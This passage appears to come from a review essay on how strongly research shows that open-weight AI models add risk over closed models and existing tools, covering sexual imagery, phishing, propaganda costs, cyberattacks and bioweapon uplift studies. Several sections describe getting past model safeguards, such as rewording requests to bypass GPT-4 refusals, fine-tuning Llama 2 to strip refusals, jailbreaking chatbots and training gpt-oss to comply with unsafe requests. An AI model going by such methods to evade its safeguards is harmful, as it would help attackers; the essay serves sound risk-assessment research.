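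Thiel and colleagues then considered new defences and their shortcomings. Developers could remove known CSAM from training data or build in watermarks that are harder to remove. Investigators could use the data that cameras store with photographs to help distinguish real photographs from generated images. The uncertainties they discuss include how better models might increase the risk and whether generated CSAM is illegal.

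These are good reasons for a high grade, but two of the clear grades seem generous. The "existing risk" question is about the harm without open models. Thiel and colleagues published their study in June 2023, ten months after the release of Stable Diffusion, and most of the generated material they found came from that series of models. The figure of less than 1 per cent therefore shows that generated images were still a small share of CSAM after open models had begun to contribute, but it does not measure the harm before then.

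The grades may also be inconsistent. Kapoor and colleagues gave the NCII study only a partial grade on marginal risk because it did not compare open models with closed ones or with tools like Photoshop. They gave the CSAM study a clear grade without citing such a comparison either, except to note that open weights make monitoring and watermarking difficult. The CSAM study does more to connect the harm to particular open models, which may justify a higher grade. But "clear" does not mean that anyone had measured the difference between open release and an alternative.

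### One paper for each harm

Each grade applies to one chosen paper, not to the harm itself. The absent grade for cyberattacks means that GovAI's report gave no evidence that open models had contributed to cyberattacks. Such evidence may have existed elsewhere, and the grade does not show that the risk was low. Kapoor and colleagues say that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed, but is not enough on its own to demonstrate added risk.

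Kapoor and colleagues graded only one paper per harm, so the grades depend heavily on which papers they chose. They looked for a study of each harm that also discussed openness, but did not require it to compare open models with anything else. They describe no systematic search for the best evidence and no independent grading by a second reader. It is therefore impossible to tell whether a low grade reflects the research on that harm as a whole or just the paper chosen.

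In a 2019 paper on how to publish research responsibly, Ovadya and Whittlestone used voice cloning to illustrate how a new capability can lead to harm. They wrote before the release of Stable Diffusion or Llama. In their account, criminals first have to realise that voice cloning could help them, then get it to work, and then find it worth continuing to use.

Ovadya and Whittlestone ask useful questions about each step, such as whether a criminal can use the software without programming skills and how hard it would be to remove a product's protections against cloning someone's voice without consent. They note that callers in the United States can easily disguise their phone number as that of a victim's relative, which would make a cloned voice more useful. They also describe an "access ratchet", in which a harmful technology becomes much harder to control once it is easy to use and profitable.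 But they do not measure how many scams use cloned voices or how often they succeed.

The paper nevertheless has the second-highest total. It received a partial grade on marginal risk for discussing how openness might matter, while the NCII study received the same grade for data showing that open models were behind the growth of services that make such images. The marginal-risk grades are more informative than the total, but they don't reflect how different these contributions are.

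The cyberattack row has a different problem, because the reviewers graded only a short passage on cyberattacks from Seger and colleagues' report on several harms. They found that it described malware creation "in very broad terms" and identified no clear attacker. They also found that it did not say how common malware attacks already were, or compare open models with closed models or information on the internet. Their description is fair, but a specialist study of cyberattacks might have done better. The choice of source is easier to defend as a check on what policymakers were reading, since the HAI brief had already linked to the GovAI report and Hazell's paper as examples of claims about the dangers of open models.

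In March 2024, 21 researchers, 16 of whom had co-written the review, responded to NTIA's request for comments in a letter hosted by Stanford HAI (2024). They reported that six of the seven studies did not provide persuasive evidence of marginal risk. They also said that some risks had received disproportionate attention from policymakers, and that the "most severe and likely" marginal risks might be NCII and CSAM.

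The grades cannot support that ranking because they do not measure severity, and a poor paper about a harm is weak evidence of how likely the harm is. The letter also draws on other evidence, including reports of real victims and the reviewers' own analysis of NCII. This evidence supports treating sexual imagery as an established harm, but it does not show that the other harms are less severe. The researchers said that concern about other forms of misuse was warranted, and that new studies of sexual imagery were appearing almost weekly.

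### What the HAI brief concluded about each harm

Nine of the 25 reviewers had already given verdicts in the HAI brief of December 2023. These verdicts are about the harms themselves, unlike the grades.

| Harm | Verdict in the brief by Bommasani and colleagues | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | No known empirical evidence that open models make society more susceptible | Spreading disinformation is harder than writing it |
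| Biological weapons | Weak evidence | The information is already public, and an attacker still needs a laboratory, equipment and expertise |
| Cyberattacks | Attacks may improve, but so will defences | Defenders can use models to find flaws too |
| Spear-phishing | Open and closed models can both write the emails | The danger lies mainly in the attached malware, which other safeguards can stop |
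| Voice-cloning scams | Unclear whether they are more effective or easier to scale than ordinary scams | Real cases exist, but so do tens of thousands of reports of traditional scams each year |
| NCII and CSAM | Open models appear to present unique risks | They make the images much easier to produce, and closed models have relatively better safeguards |

The brief argues that for disinformation, biological weapons and spear-phishing, the model helps with one step but a different step limits the harm. Someone who can write a thousand false articles still needs people to read them, and someone with instructions for making a pathogen still has to make it. The reviewers reasoned similarly when they graded Musser's paper. They accepted that language models reduce the cost of writing propaganda, but thought that distributing it, through work such as maintaining fake accounts and evading moderators,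 would probably cost much more.

The argument depends on its account of the limiting step, which is incomplete for spear-phishing. Many scammers send emails that contain no malware, asking the recipient to type a password into a fake website or pay a false invoice. Protection against malicious software does little to stop someone who pays willingly. The brief is more convincing in its claim that the text of these emails is usually harmless in itself, which is why closed models may write them too.

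The brief's verdict on cyberattacks relies on Google's demonstration that language models can greatly improve the detection of flaws in open-source software. This shows that defenders benefit, but not that they benefit more than attackers. The brief also does not measure existing risk or the effect of defences. It would have many of the gaps, if judged by the six questions, that the reviewers later found in other people's work.

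*Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, a post by the same researchers as the brief, calls the evidence for several risks, including biosecurity and cybersecurity, "overstated", which is stronger than the brief's description of it as limited. The post also recommends investing in early warning indicators, because risks could still emerge.

### Full analysis of automated vulnerability detection

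Kapoor and colleagues also worked through all six questions themselves for two kinds of misuse. One was automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find flaws that an attacker could exploit. This is a different threat from the malware creation they had graded in GovAI's report, so their verdict on vulnerability detection does not fill the gap in the cyberattack row. They warn that researchers often lump such threats together.

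Potential attackers range from individual hackers to states. They have an advantage because they need only one usable flaw, while defenders have to protect against all of them. Attackers had automated tools long before foundation models. Fuzzing tools, for example, feed a program many unusual inputs to see which make it fail. Defenders use the same tools to find and fix flaws first, put several layers of protection around important systems, and pay outside researchers who report problems.

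The reviewers knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated vulnerability detection with open models. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools for this purpose, but it was unclear whether those tools used open models. Closed models are easier to monitor, but their developers may not be able to tell an attacker from a programmer checking their own code. To illustrate this, the reviewers showed ChatGPT and Llama 2 code with a recently reported flaw and made the same request a conscientious programmer would make. Both models identified the flaw.

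The reviewers were optimistic about new defences. Language models had already extended the coverage of a widely used fuzzing tool, and Google was using them to explain what suspicious files do. Defenders also have better access to their own systems than attackers do. The reviewers concluded that the marginal risk was low at the time.

That conclusion depends on three stated assumptions: defenders will keep better access to the best tools, they will invest in using them, and more capable models will not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. The first has become less secure. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a considerably narrower gap between open and closed models, and cites an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that open models are six months to a year behind. Defenders who use the best closed models still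 have a head start, but they have to find and repair flaws within that time, so the 2024 conclusion is not a reliable guide to the risk from open models in 2026.

### Full analysis of altered intimate images

The other analysis covers digitally altered NCII, in which someone turns a picture of a real person into a sexual one. The perpetrators are typically individuals or groups on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram, and they target both public figures and people they know.

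Non-consensual intimate imagery also existed before foundation models. People had used Photoshop to make it since at least 2009, and face-swapping software later made this easier. By 2020, a Telegram bot had used older techniques to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Defences were weak because the software ran on ordinary computers and had already spread widely. Platforms could remove images, and the nonprofit Stop NCII coordinated removals across several of them.

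Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added considerable risk to this baseline. A user can fine-tune an image generator to depict a particular person, and once someone shares that model, people without technical skills can use it far more easily than Photoshop. Developers of closed models can block such requests, whereas users of open models can easily get around the safeguards. There were also several documented incidents with real victims.

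The reviewers saw no easy defence. Many image generators run on a phone or laptop, so preventing their spread is generally not feasible. Acting against models made specifically for NCII and against the distribution of the images is more practical, but people can move to anonymous or encrypted services. The reviewers also doubted that safeguards on future models would help much, since existing models would remain available.

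This analysis has stronger evidence than the one on vulnerability detection because it identifies a new ability, explains why closed models are different, and cites actual victims. It still does not estimate how many images or victims there would have been without open models. The figure of 100,000 images comes from one older service, and there is no comparable figure for open models, so "considerable" is a judgement rather than a calculated difference.

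The added risk also depends on which release is being assessed. Compared with a world that had only Photoshop and closed models, the release of open image generators added considerable risk. But a new image generator may add little unless it is better or easier to use than the open ones people already have. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that such shifting baselines can conceal a rise in total risk, because each release may look like a small addition to the last.

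### Later versions and uptake

The stated conclusions changed little in the published versions. In the abstract of the July 2024 ICML paper, Kapoor and colleagues replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3 as an example of an open model, but still found existing research insufficient to characterise marginal risk. In the *Science* article that October, Bommasani and colleagues again described the evidence as limited overall, with NCII and CSAM as the documented exceptions.

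*International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus on the reviewers' central idea, that people should judge the risks of openness against existing alternatives. But according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare open models with existing tools and closed models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites the review when it says that the additional risk from open models, compared with closed ones, remains unclear.

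## Demonstrations and cost estimates for phishing, disinformation and pathogens

Kapoor and colleagues found no evidence of marginal risk in the papers they graded on spear-phishing, disinformation and biological weapons. All three papers date from 2023. Their authors showed that a language model could help produce something harmful, or estimated what it would cost to do so, which covers only the first step towards harm. For spear-phishing, the whole process is roughly

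*harm = emails sent × share that reach a reader × share of readers deceived × loss per victim*.

A demonstration can show that a model can write phishing emails, and a cost estimate can indicate whether criminals could afford to send more of them, but neither provides the other three terms.

### Emails to members of Parliament

In *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models*, Hazell (2023) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two closed OpenAI models, to write personalised emails for more than 600 British members of Parliament. GPT-4 wrote a program to collect the politicians' Wikipedia pages, and GPT-3.5 turned the pages into short biographies. The models then wrote emails from imaginary constituents, asking each politician to open an attached report. One GPT-4 sample mentioned the member's trade-union family and earlier career. Hazell had no formal background in cybersecurity and needed only a few hours.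 OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to refuse such requests, but simply rewording them bypassed the refusals.

The abstract of Hazell's paper puts the cost at a fraction of a cent per email, which fits only GPT-3.5. In the paper itself, Hazell gives less than a cent for GPT-3.5 and two cents for an example from GPT-4, and estimates that Anthropic's Claude could write 1,000 emails for $10 in under two hours.

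Tailoring a message used to take human labour, so fraudsters reserved it for valuable targets. If a fraudster spends $10 of labour on each email and one recipient in 1,000 falls for it, each success costs $10,000, and only wealthy or powerful people are worth targeting. At two cents an email and the same success rate, each success costs $20, and almost anyone becomes a possible target.

But that calculation depends on the success rate, which Hazell did not measure. The paper reports no attempt to deliver the emails, get them past a spam filter or find out whether anyone would believe them. The only evidence that they were realistic is Hazell's own judgment, and Hazell concedes that parts were exaggerated or contrived. Later researchers did run trials with human targets.

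The paper's evidence that actual attacks changed comes from the security company Darktrace, which reported a 135 per cent rise in "novel social engineering attacks" on its customers between January and February 2023 and attributed it to chatbots such as ChatGPT. A change over one month could have other causes, and ChatGPT was a closed service, so even a correct attribution would provide little evidence about open release.

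Hazell tried one open model, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA. Its sample email looked superficially about as good as GPT-3.5's, but its output varied more and was sometimes irrelevant. Hazell saw little evidence at the time that open language models could cause significant harm through large-scale cybercrime, and advised policymakers not to rush to regulate them. The HAI brief cited the paper as an example of claims about the dangers of open models, but Hazell's conclusion was more cautious than that citation suggests.

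### A reader's objection

After Kapoor and colleagues summarised their review in a blog post, a reader asked how they could find no evidence of marginal risk when Hazell had shown that language models can help scale up spear-phishing. Kapoor and colleagues replied that Hazell had shown only that models help with writing the emails, and had no evidence that the emails could get past existing defences, such as spam filters and the protections built into operating systems. They added that Hazell had not shown that open models were riskier than closed ones, whose developers might also fail to recognise a harmless-looking email as part of a fraud.

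The reader accepted that the paper had not tested these things, but expected AI-written emails to get past defences at least as well as those written by people, because more thought could go into them. The reader also thought that open models must be riskier, since nobody can detect or prevent misuse of a model once its safeguards are gone. The authors agreed that AI-written emails might turn out to be more effective. They disagreed about closed models, because only the link or attachment is malicious and the model has no access to what is behind it. They added that a model that refused to write any persuasive, personalised email would also refuse marketers.

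A further comment was that the company running a closed model sees more than one email at a time. It has the user's login details and all of their requests, and can compare them with other users' behaviour. This is a good objection, because a single letter from a constituent would not look suspicious, but the company could notice 600 of them from the same account, each in a different invented name. It is a reason to think that *s*, the share of users whom a closed model's safeguards stop, is above zero for spear-phishing. Nobody in the exchange had a figure for *s*, so it was still true that Hazell's paper did not show a difference between open and closed models.

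### The price of propaganda

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, estimated how much a propagandist could save by having a language model draft social media posts for a person to check. If a writer earns *w* dollars an hour and produces *L* posts an hour, a handwritten post costs *w/L*. With a model, a usable post costs

*(w/αL + IC) / p*.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range | Midpoint |
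|---|---|---|---|
| *w* | Hourly wage | $1.41–$9.53 | $5.47 |
| *L* | Handwritten posts per hour | 5–25 | 15 |
| *α* | How many times faster a person can generate and review a draft than write a post | 2–10 | 6 |
| *IC* | Computing cost per draft | $0.0006–$0.024 | about $0.01 |
| *p* | Share of drafts that are usable | Varies by scenario | – |

Dividing by *p*, the share of drafts that are usable, accounts for the time a person spends reading the rest. Computing costs are small, so the model saves money roughly whenever *α*, the number of drafts a person can review in the time it takes to write one post, is greater than 1/*p*. If *α* is six, for example, more than about one draft in six must be usable.

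Assume that a campaign needs 10 million posts and that three out of four of the model's drafts are usable. At the midpoints of Musser's ranges, a handwritten post costs $5.47 / 15, or about 36 cents. A draft costs $5.47 / 90 for the person's time plus 1 cent for computing, or about 7 cents, and dividing by 0.75 gives 9 cents per usable post. The saving is 27 cents a post, or $2.7 million for the campaign. Musser instead drew 10,000 random combinations of values from the ranges and found an average saving of $3 million, with a 95 per cent interval from $430,000 to $9.4 million. On average, the model began to save money once a quarter of its drafts were usable.

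The interval is wide because little is known about propagandists' costs. Musser took figures for wages and output from job advertisements and news reports about Russian operations, mainly the Internet Research Agency. The values for *α* come from programmers using AI to complete code, which may not resemble reviewing political posts.

### Open models and monitored ones

Unlike Hazell, Musser compared open and closed models directly. The developer of a closed model can look for propaganda and shut down the accounts responsible. In Musser's cost model, the developer detects each draft with probability *λ*, and each detection costs the propagandist *P*, the wages for the half hour to two hours a worker needs to set up a new account. Monitoring therefore adds *λP* to the average cost of a draft.

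If the only alternative is writing by hand, monitoring has to detect about 4 per cent of drafts before a propagandist gives up on a closed model that is usable three-quarters of the time. At that point it has wiped out the whole $3 million saving. If an open model is also available, the propagandist switches to it as soon as

*λP > (w/αL + IC) × [p(closed) − p(open)] / p(open)*.

The right-hand side is the cost of one draft multiplied by the closed model's proportional advantage in quality. If that advantage is small, even light monitoring drives the propagandist to the open model, and stricter monitoring cannot add any further cost. Musser found that if the open model was 90 per cent as reliable as the closed one, and both produced usable drafts more than half the time, monitoring could add less than $250,000 to the cost of a campaign of 10 million posts.

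The paper later gives a limit of $740,000 when 70 per cent of the open model's drafts are usable. That figure is hard to reconcile with the formula, which gives roughly $100,000 if 75 per cent of the closed model's drafts are usable, and about $430,000 even if all of them are.

A large propaganda operation would quickly recover the cost of setting up an open model. In one scenario, a propagandist spends $600 to fine-tune an open model until it matches a closed model whose developer detects one draft in 1,000. The open model is then cheaper for any campaign of more than roughly 130,000 posts. Musser estimates, from data covering parts of 2018 to 2021, that Twitter removed more than 10 million posts linked to each of Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

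Kapoor and colleagues gave Musser's paper no credit for evidence of marginal risk. This seems harsh, because Musser estimates what propagandists would pay with and without an open model. But the difference depends on how often developers detect propaganda, and Musser had no data on that. If developers catch fewer than one draft in 1,000, monitoring costs propagandists very little, so switching to an open model of similar quality would save them very little.

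### The missing cost of distribution

Musser's estimates cover only the cost of writing. Kapoor and colleagues objected that distribution would probably cost much more. Musser acknowledges that it may, and that the fixed cost of maintaining fake accounts could "dwarf" the cost of writing.

If distributing the campaign's 10 million posts cost $20 million, and writing them by hand cost another $4.4 million on Musser's average figures, the total would be $24.4 million. A model that saved $3 million would cut the writing cost by more than two-thirds but the total by only 12 per cent. If the number of working accounts limits how much a propagandist can publish, cheaper text will not make the campaign any larger.

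Because of this omission, Musser's figures could also understate the value of a language model to propagandists. Investigators often identify covert networks by text that many accounts have copied or by mistakes that a native speaker would not make, and a language model can avoid both. If its posts help fake accounts survive longer, it also reduces the cost of distribution.

Musser also doubted that propagandists always choose the cheapest method. In early 2023, networks of Twitter accounts posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message, apparently because their operators were using ChatGPT to write posts without checking the output. By Musser's estimates, a fine-tuned open model would have been cheaper for all but small campaigns, but a closed chatbot was easier to use.

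### The pathogen hackathon

For their study of biological weapons, Gopal and colleagues recruited 17 people in the Boston area, from complete beginners in biology to graduate students in synthetic biology. None specialised in virology. The participants had one to three hours to play terrorists trying to find out how to obtain a dangerous virus. The researchers chose a virus they thought unlikely to cause a pandemic today.

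Each participant used two versions of Llama 2 side by side. The ordinary version had Meta's safeguards. Other developers had removed them from the altered version by fine-tuning it, at a cost of about $200. Gopal and colleagues then trained the altered version on virology papers for about $20, which did not appreciably change its accuracy or abilities.

The participants had instructions to state their malicious purpose openly, and 11 of them followed these closely. The ordinary version almost always refused openly malicious requests, while the altered version nearly always tried to answer them. All but one participant found the altered version much more helpful.

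To judge success, the researchers privately listed the information a person would need for each of several possible routes to the virus, then checked the participants' chat logs against the list. A participant succeeded by obtaining all the information for at least one route. Nobody did, though one person came very close. The researchers then questioned the altered model themselves and obtained every missing item. They estimated that it could take a user through the easiest route in 30 minutes, if the user could recognise and ignore its mistakes.

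The people who ran the follow-up tests had written the checklist and knew what to ask for. The hackathon participants did not know what to ask for, and they wasted considerable time on facts and references that the models had invented. The follow-up therefore shows that the model contained the information, while the hackathon is better evidence of what a beginner could get out of it in an afternoon. Neither tested laboratory work. Gopal and colleagues wrote that the routes would be feasible for someone with suitable laboratory skills.

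The design also makes it hard to isolate the effect of the safeguards. Participants could use an answer from either model to write their next question to both. No group used only one model, or only web search, so the results cannot show how much more the altered version helped participants. According to the paper, the ordinary version had the same abilities and would reveal the information after laborious jailbreaking.

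Gopal and colleagues expected the objection that people could find the information elsewhere. They replied that a model can be dangerous without supplying anything new, because it makes scattered information easier to find and understand, and people are more likely to attempt something that looks easy. This is plausible, since people use chatbots for ordinary research for the same reason. A comparison with web search could have tested whether the model saves time and effort.

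An earlier exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had even fewer controls. Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, divided non-scientist students and instructors into three groups of three or four and gave them an hour to ask chatbots about causing a pandemic. The chatbots named potential pandemic pathogens and described in general terms how someone might acquire them. Two groups used known jailbreaks to get past occasional refusals, and the third encountered no refusals.

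Soice and colleagues call this a qualitative exercise, "not a rigorous set" of experiments, and say that they kept no detailed records. The groups could use several closed models and some open ones, and the paper does not separate the results by model. The paper shares two authors with the hackathon study, so the two are not independent. The exercise reasonably supported a warning that the safeguards of early 2023 were weak, but it provides almost no evidence about open release.

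### Worst-case tests before release

Developers have since begun to test how dangerous an attacker could make an open model. Before OpenAI released its two open gpt-oss language models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They pointed out that developers of earlier open models had usually reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, which is weak evidence of what the model would do after an attacker altered it.

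The OpenAI team imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, who could improve a finished model but could not train an equally good one from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without damaging its other abilities. For biology, they also trained it on specialist material and taught it to use a web browser better. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

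OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the tests were meant to determine whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability in either field, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI defines High capability in biology as giving beginners meaningful help, beyond what they would otherwise have, in creating known biological threats. The company's safety advisory group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either field.

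In biology, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of OpenAI's tests and lower on the rest. On tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk, it scored about as well as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open model from China. On most of OpenAI's biology tests, at least one existing open model already scored as well or nearly as well as the unaltered gpt-oss. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. Every version scored below o3, and no model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

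Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and using the browser. This fits the hackathon results, where cheap fine-tuning removed the safeguards but a little extra virology training made no noticeable difference.

These tests improve on the demonstrations of 2023 mainly because they have baselines, but the choice of baseline for biology still affects the result. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that had no safeguards, to represent an attacker who gets around them, which in effect set *s* to zero. The open release would have seemed to add more risk if they had compared it with a closed model whose safeguards worked. The comparison with other open models has the opposite bias, because the team fine-tuned only its own model and so probably overstated its lead over the others.

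The tests still measure capability. Most are harmless stand-ins for difficult steps in an attack, and no beginner attempted a task with the model's help. In the abstract of the conference version, Wallace and colleagues (2026) conclude that the "net new harm" from releasing gpt-oss is limited. The test scores support this judgement about consequences only indirectly.

Researchers now widely recommend this kind of testing for open models but have not agreed on how to do it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* treats it as a necessary step before release and lists many ways to alter a model besides fine-tuning, such as merging it with another model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also considers such tests necessary but says it is unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously. A developer can always miss a method that an attacker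 later finds. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, so a test that assumes a determined, well-funded expert does not describe the typical user.

Testers now examine closed models in a similar way. SecureBio, where several of the hackathon study's researchers worked, tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards alongside versions that had them. SecureBio reports that an early version with its external filters switched off rarely refused one set of dangerous requests (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them, as did every version with the full safeguards. Gopal and colleagues had assumed that future safeguards would work. Tests like these provide some evidence about that assumption, although refusing a fixed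 set of requests is easier than stopping a persistent attacker.

OpenAI's reassuring result for gpt-oss applies to the models of mid-2025. Even then, the company treated its closed ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology. Open models have since moved much closer to the best closed ones, and the developer of such a model could not justify its release by comparing it with o3. CBS News reports in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, outperformed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch, though it trailed the top closed models overall.

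A developer could still argue that other open models were nearly as capable, but Wallace and colleagues warned against relying on that argument alone, since many small increases can add up. They recommended that developers also assess a model's total risk, regardless of what is already available.

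## Experiments comparing people with and without a language model

Gopal and colleagues could not say how much Llama 2 had helped the participants in their hackathon, because they had no comparison group limited to web search. An experiment can measure this by giving everyone the same task and letting only some of them use a model. The resulting improvement in performance is called uplift. RAND and OpenAI published experiments of this kind on biological weapons in January 2024, and by 2026 other researchers had used the method in laboratory studies. These studies measure the effect of having a model, not the effect of releasing its weights.

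### RAND's interim and final reports

In RAND's interim report of October 2023, subtitled *A Red-Team Approach*, Mouton and colleagues described their method and reported that language models could generate worrying text about biological attacks. They left open whether the text would help an attacker in practice. The final report of January 2024, subtitled *Results of a Red-Team Study*, answered that question by comparing teams with and without a chatbot.

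The final report also contains several worrying conversations with chatbots. Mouton and colleagues compared teams that had chatbots with teams that did not, and judged that the chatbots' answers generally repeated what was already online and gave the teams no meaningful advantage. They call such answers "unfortunate" and reserve "harmful" for output that would substantially increase the danger an attacker poses.

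Twelve teams of three took part in the main experiment. The researchers wrote four scenarios, each with a different attacker: a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a faction trying to destabilise a region, and a private military company. Three teams worked on each scenario. One had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two large language model (LLM) chatbots, which RAND called LLM A and LLM B. RAND assigned these tools to the teams at random. Over seven weeks, each member could spend up to 80 hours on a written plan of attack.

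Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Mouton and colleagues combined a plan's biological score *b* and its operational score *o* into one measure:

*viability = √(b × o)*

Both parts of an attack must work, so the formula penalises a plan that is strong in one and weak in the other. Two scores of 3 give a viability of 3, while scores of 5 and 1 give 2.2.

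| Information available | Teams | Mean viability |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 |
| Internet and LLM A | 4 | 3.64 |
| Internet and LLM B | 4 | 2.96 |
| Both chatbot groups together | 8 | 3.30 |

Teams with a chatbot scored 0.22 points lower on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). If chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide 64 per cent of the time, and researchers usually require a figure below 5 per cent.

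With only twelve teams, the estimate is imprecise. The report's test statistic implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points, so the chatbots may have made the plans considerably worse or noticeably better. Mouton and colleagues estimate that their sample could have detected a change of about 1 point, and that detecting a change of 0.22 points would require a sample ten times as large.

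The RAND report nevertheless concludes that the models of summer 2023 could not help plan a biological attack. RAND's announcement went further, stating, as Walsh quotes it, that language models "do not increase the risk" of such an attack by a non-state actor. The results do not support either statement that firmly. The report is more careful at the end, where it notes that the results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

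Three extra teams worked on one of the scenarios with a chatbot. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or chatbots, and they produced two of the three least viable plans in the study. The third was skilled at jailbreaking, and its plan scored 5.24, the highest of all 15. Judging by its chat logs, this team did well mainly because its members read the scientific literature closely, rather than because of their skill with the chatbot. Only four experts scored its plan, and they did so without the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team probably mattered more than whether it had a chatbot.

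Readers cannot tell from the report whether the two models were open, because Mouton and colleagues withheld the names to keep readers from drawing conclusions about a particular product. They report that both models had safeguards and that they tested no fine-tuned models. LLM A refused so many detailed questions that its users fell back on web search. Someone with an open model could have removed those refusals, so the experiment did not test the feature of open release that matters most for misuse. It also covered only one harm, so readers cannot use its result to rank biological weapons against phishing, disinformation or any other harm.

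### OpenAI's study of 100 people

Later the same month, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a larger experiment, in which 100 people worked alone. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience. The other fifty were student-level participants who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, had access to only the internet, while the other half also had GPT-4.

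The participants answered written questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, usually spending 20 to 30 minutes on each. An expert scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation without knowing which came from people with GPT-4, and a second expert checked the scores. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult the participants found it. The participants did no laboratory work, so the study tested only whether they could find and write down information.

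| Average gain from GPT-4, in points | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Students | 0.25 | 0.41 |

GPT-4 did not save time or make the tasks feel easier, and scores for innovation were low with or without it. OpenAI warned that the gain in completeness might reflect only the length of the model's answers, since people who search the web don't always write down every detail they find. For accuracy, an early mistake cancelled the points for later steps, so, as Walsh points out, someone who got everything else right could score about the same as someone who knew nothing.

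GPT-4 helped experts more than students, but the study cannot establish whether this was because the experts knew how to use its answers or because they had a different version of the model. The experts had a special version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards.

The experts' result is more useful for judging open release because they used a model that answers without refusing, which resembles an open model with its safeguards removed. The expert comparison therefore approximates what an open model as capable as GPT-4 would add to web search.

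### The dispute over significance

OpenAI described the gains as mild and reported that none was statistically significant. The second finding depended on a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold for significance when researchers run many tests. The study made 50 comparisons, using five measures on five tasks in two groups. If GPT-4 had no effect and each test had a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, two or three would still appear significant. The correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each p-value had to be below 0.001 instead of 0.05.

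In a footnote, OpenAI said the difference would have been statistically significant if it had assessed only total accuracy, because it would not have needed to correct for multiple comparisons. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that this was the right test. He said the correction suits a search through many unrelated outcomes with no hypothesis in mind, whereas OpenAI had one obvious question, whether a language model makes people more accurate. In his view, the correction made a real result look like chance.

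Marcus is right that testing total accuracy addresses the main question better than running 50 separate tests. However, choosing a single measure after seeing the data can also mislead, and OpenAI had not presented total accuracy as the main outcome. Marcus himself proposed a larger study of experts with a single test registered in advance.

Marcus also observed that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which would happen one time in 32 if each task were a coin toss. This argument is weaker because the same 50 experts did every task, so if the GPT-4 group happened to include better biologists, it would probably have done better on most tasks.

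OpenAI partly agreed with its critic about the statistics. It noted that standard methods are designed to prevent false alarms, but in a study meant to give early warning of danger, missing a real effect may be much worse than a false alarm.

### Why a small trial can miss a real effect

Statistical power is the probability that a study will find a significant result if an effect of a given size exists. OpenAI's figures provide an example. To look for worrying performances, the company counted the people who scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy on each task. On one task, 1 of the 25 experts without GPT-4 reached that score, compared with 4 of the 25 with it.

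The increase was fourfold, but only five experts reached the score, four with GPT-4 and one without. If GPT-4 made no difference and five of the 50 experts were going to reach the score anyway, at least four of them would be in the GPT-4 group by chance about 17 per cent of the time, so the result is well short of statistical significance.

Now suppose that the true success rates really are 4 per cent without the model and 16 per cent with it. With 25 people in each group, an exact one-sided test at the 5 per cent level gives a significant result only if

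- nobody succeeds without the model and at least five succeed with it;
- one person succeeds without it and at least six with it;
- two people succeed without it and at least eight with it;

and so on. The chance of any of these outcomes is about 22 per cent. A trial of this size would miss a real fourfold effect nearly four times in five.

For an 80 per cent chance of finding the effect, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

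*n = 6.2 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²*,

where *p* is the success rate without the model and *q* is the rate with it. For 4 and 16 per cent, *n* is about 75. If the model only doubles the rate, from 4 to 8 per cent, *n* is about 430. Rare successes and modest effects thus require very large trials, and both are likely in research on biological weapons.

### The argument that models had already become dangerous

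RAND later published a much more alarming assessment, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025). Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments have relied too much on the idea that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, meaning skill that is hard to put into words. They give the example of a Norwegian ultranationalist who made an explosive through complex chemical syntheses, and argue that language models can describe much of what such a project needs.

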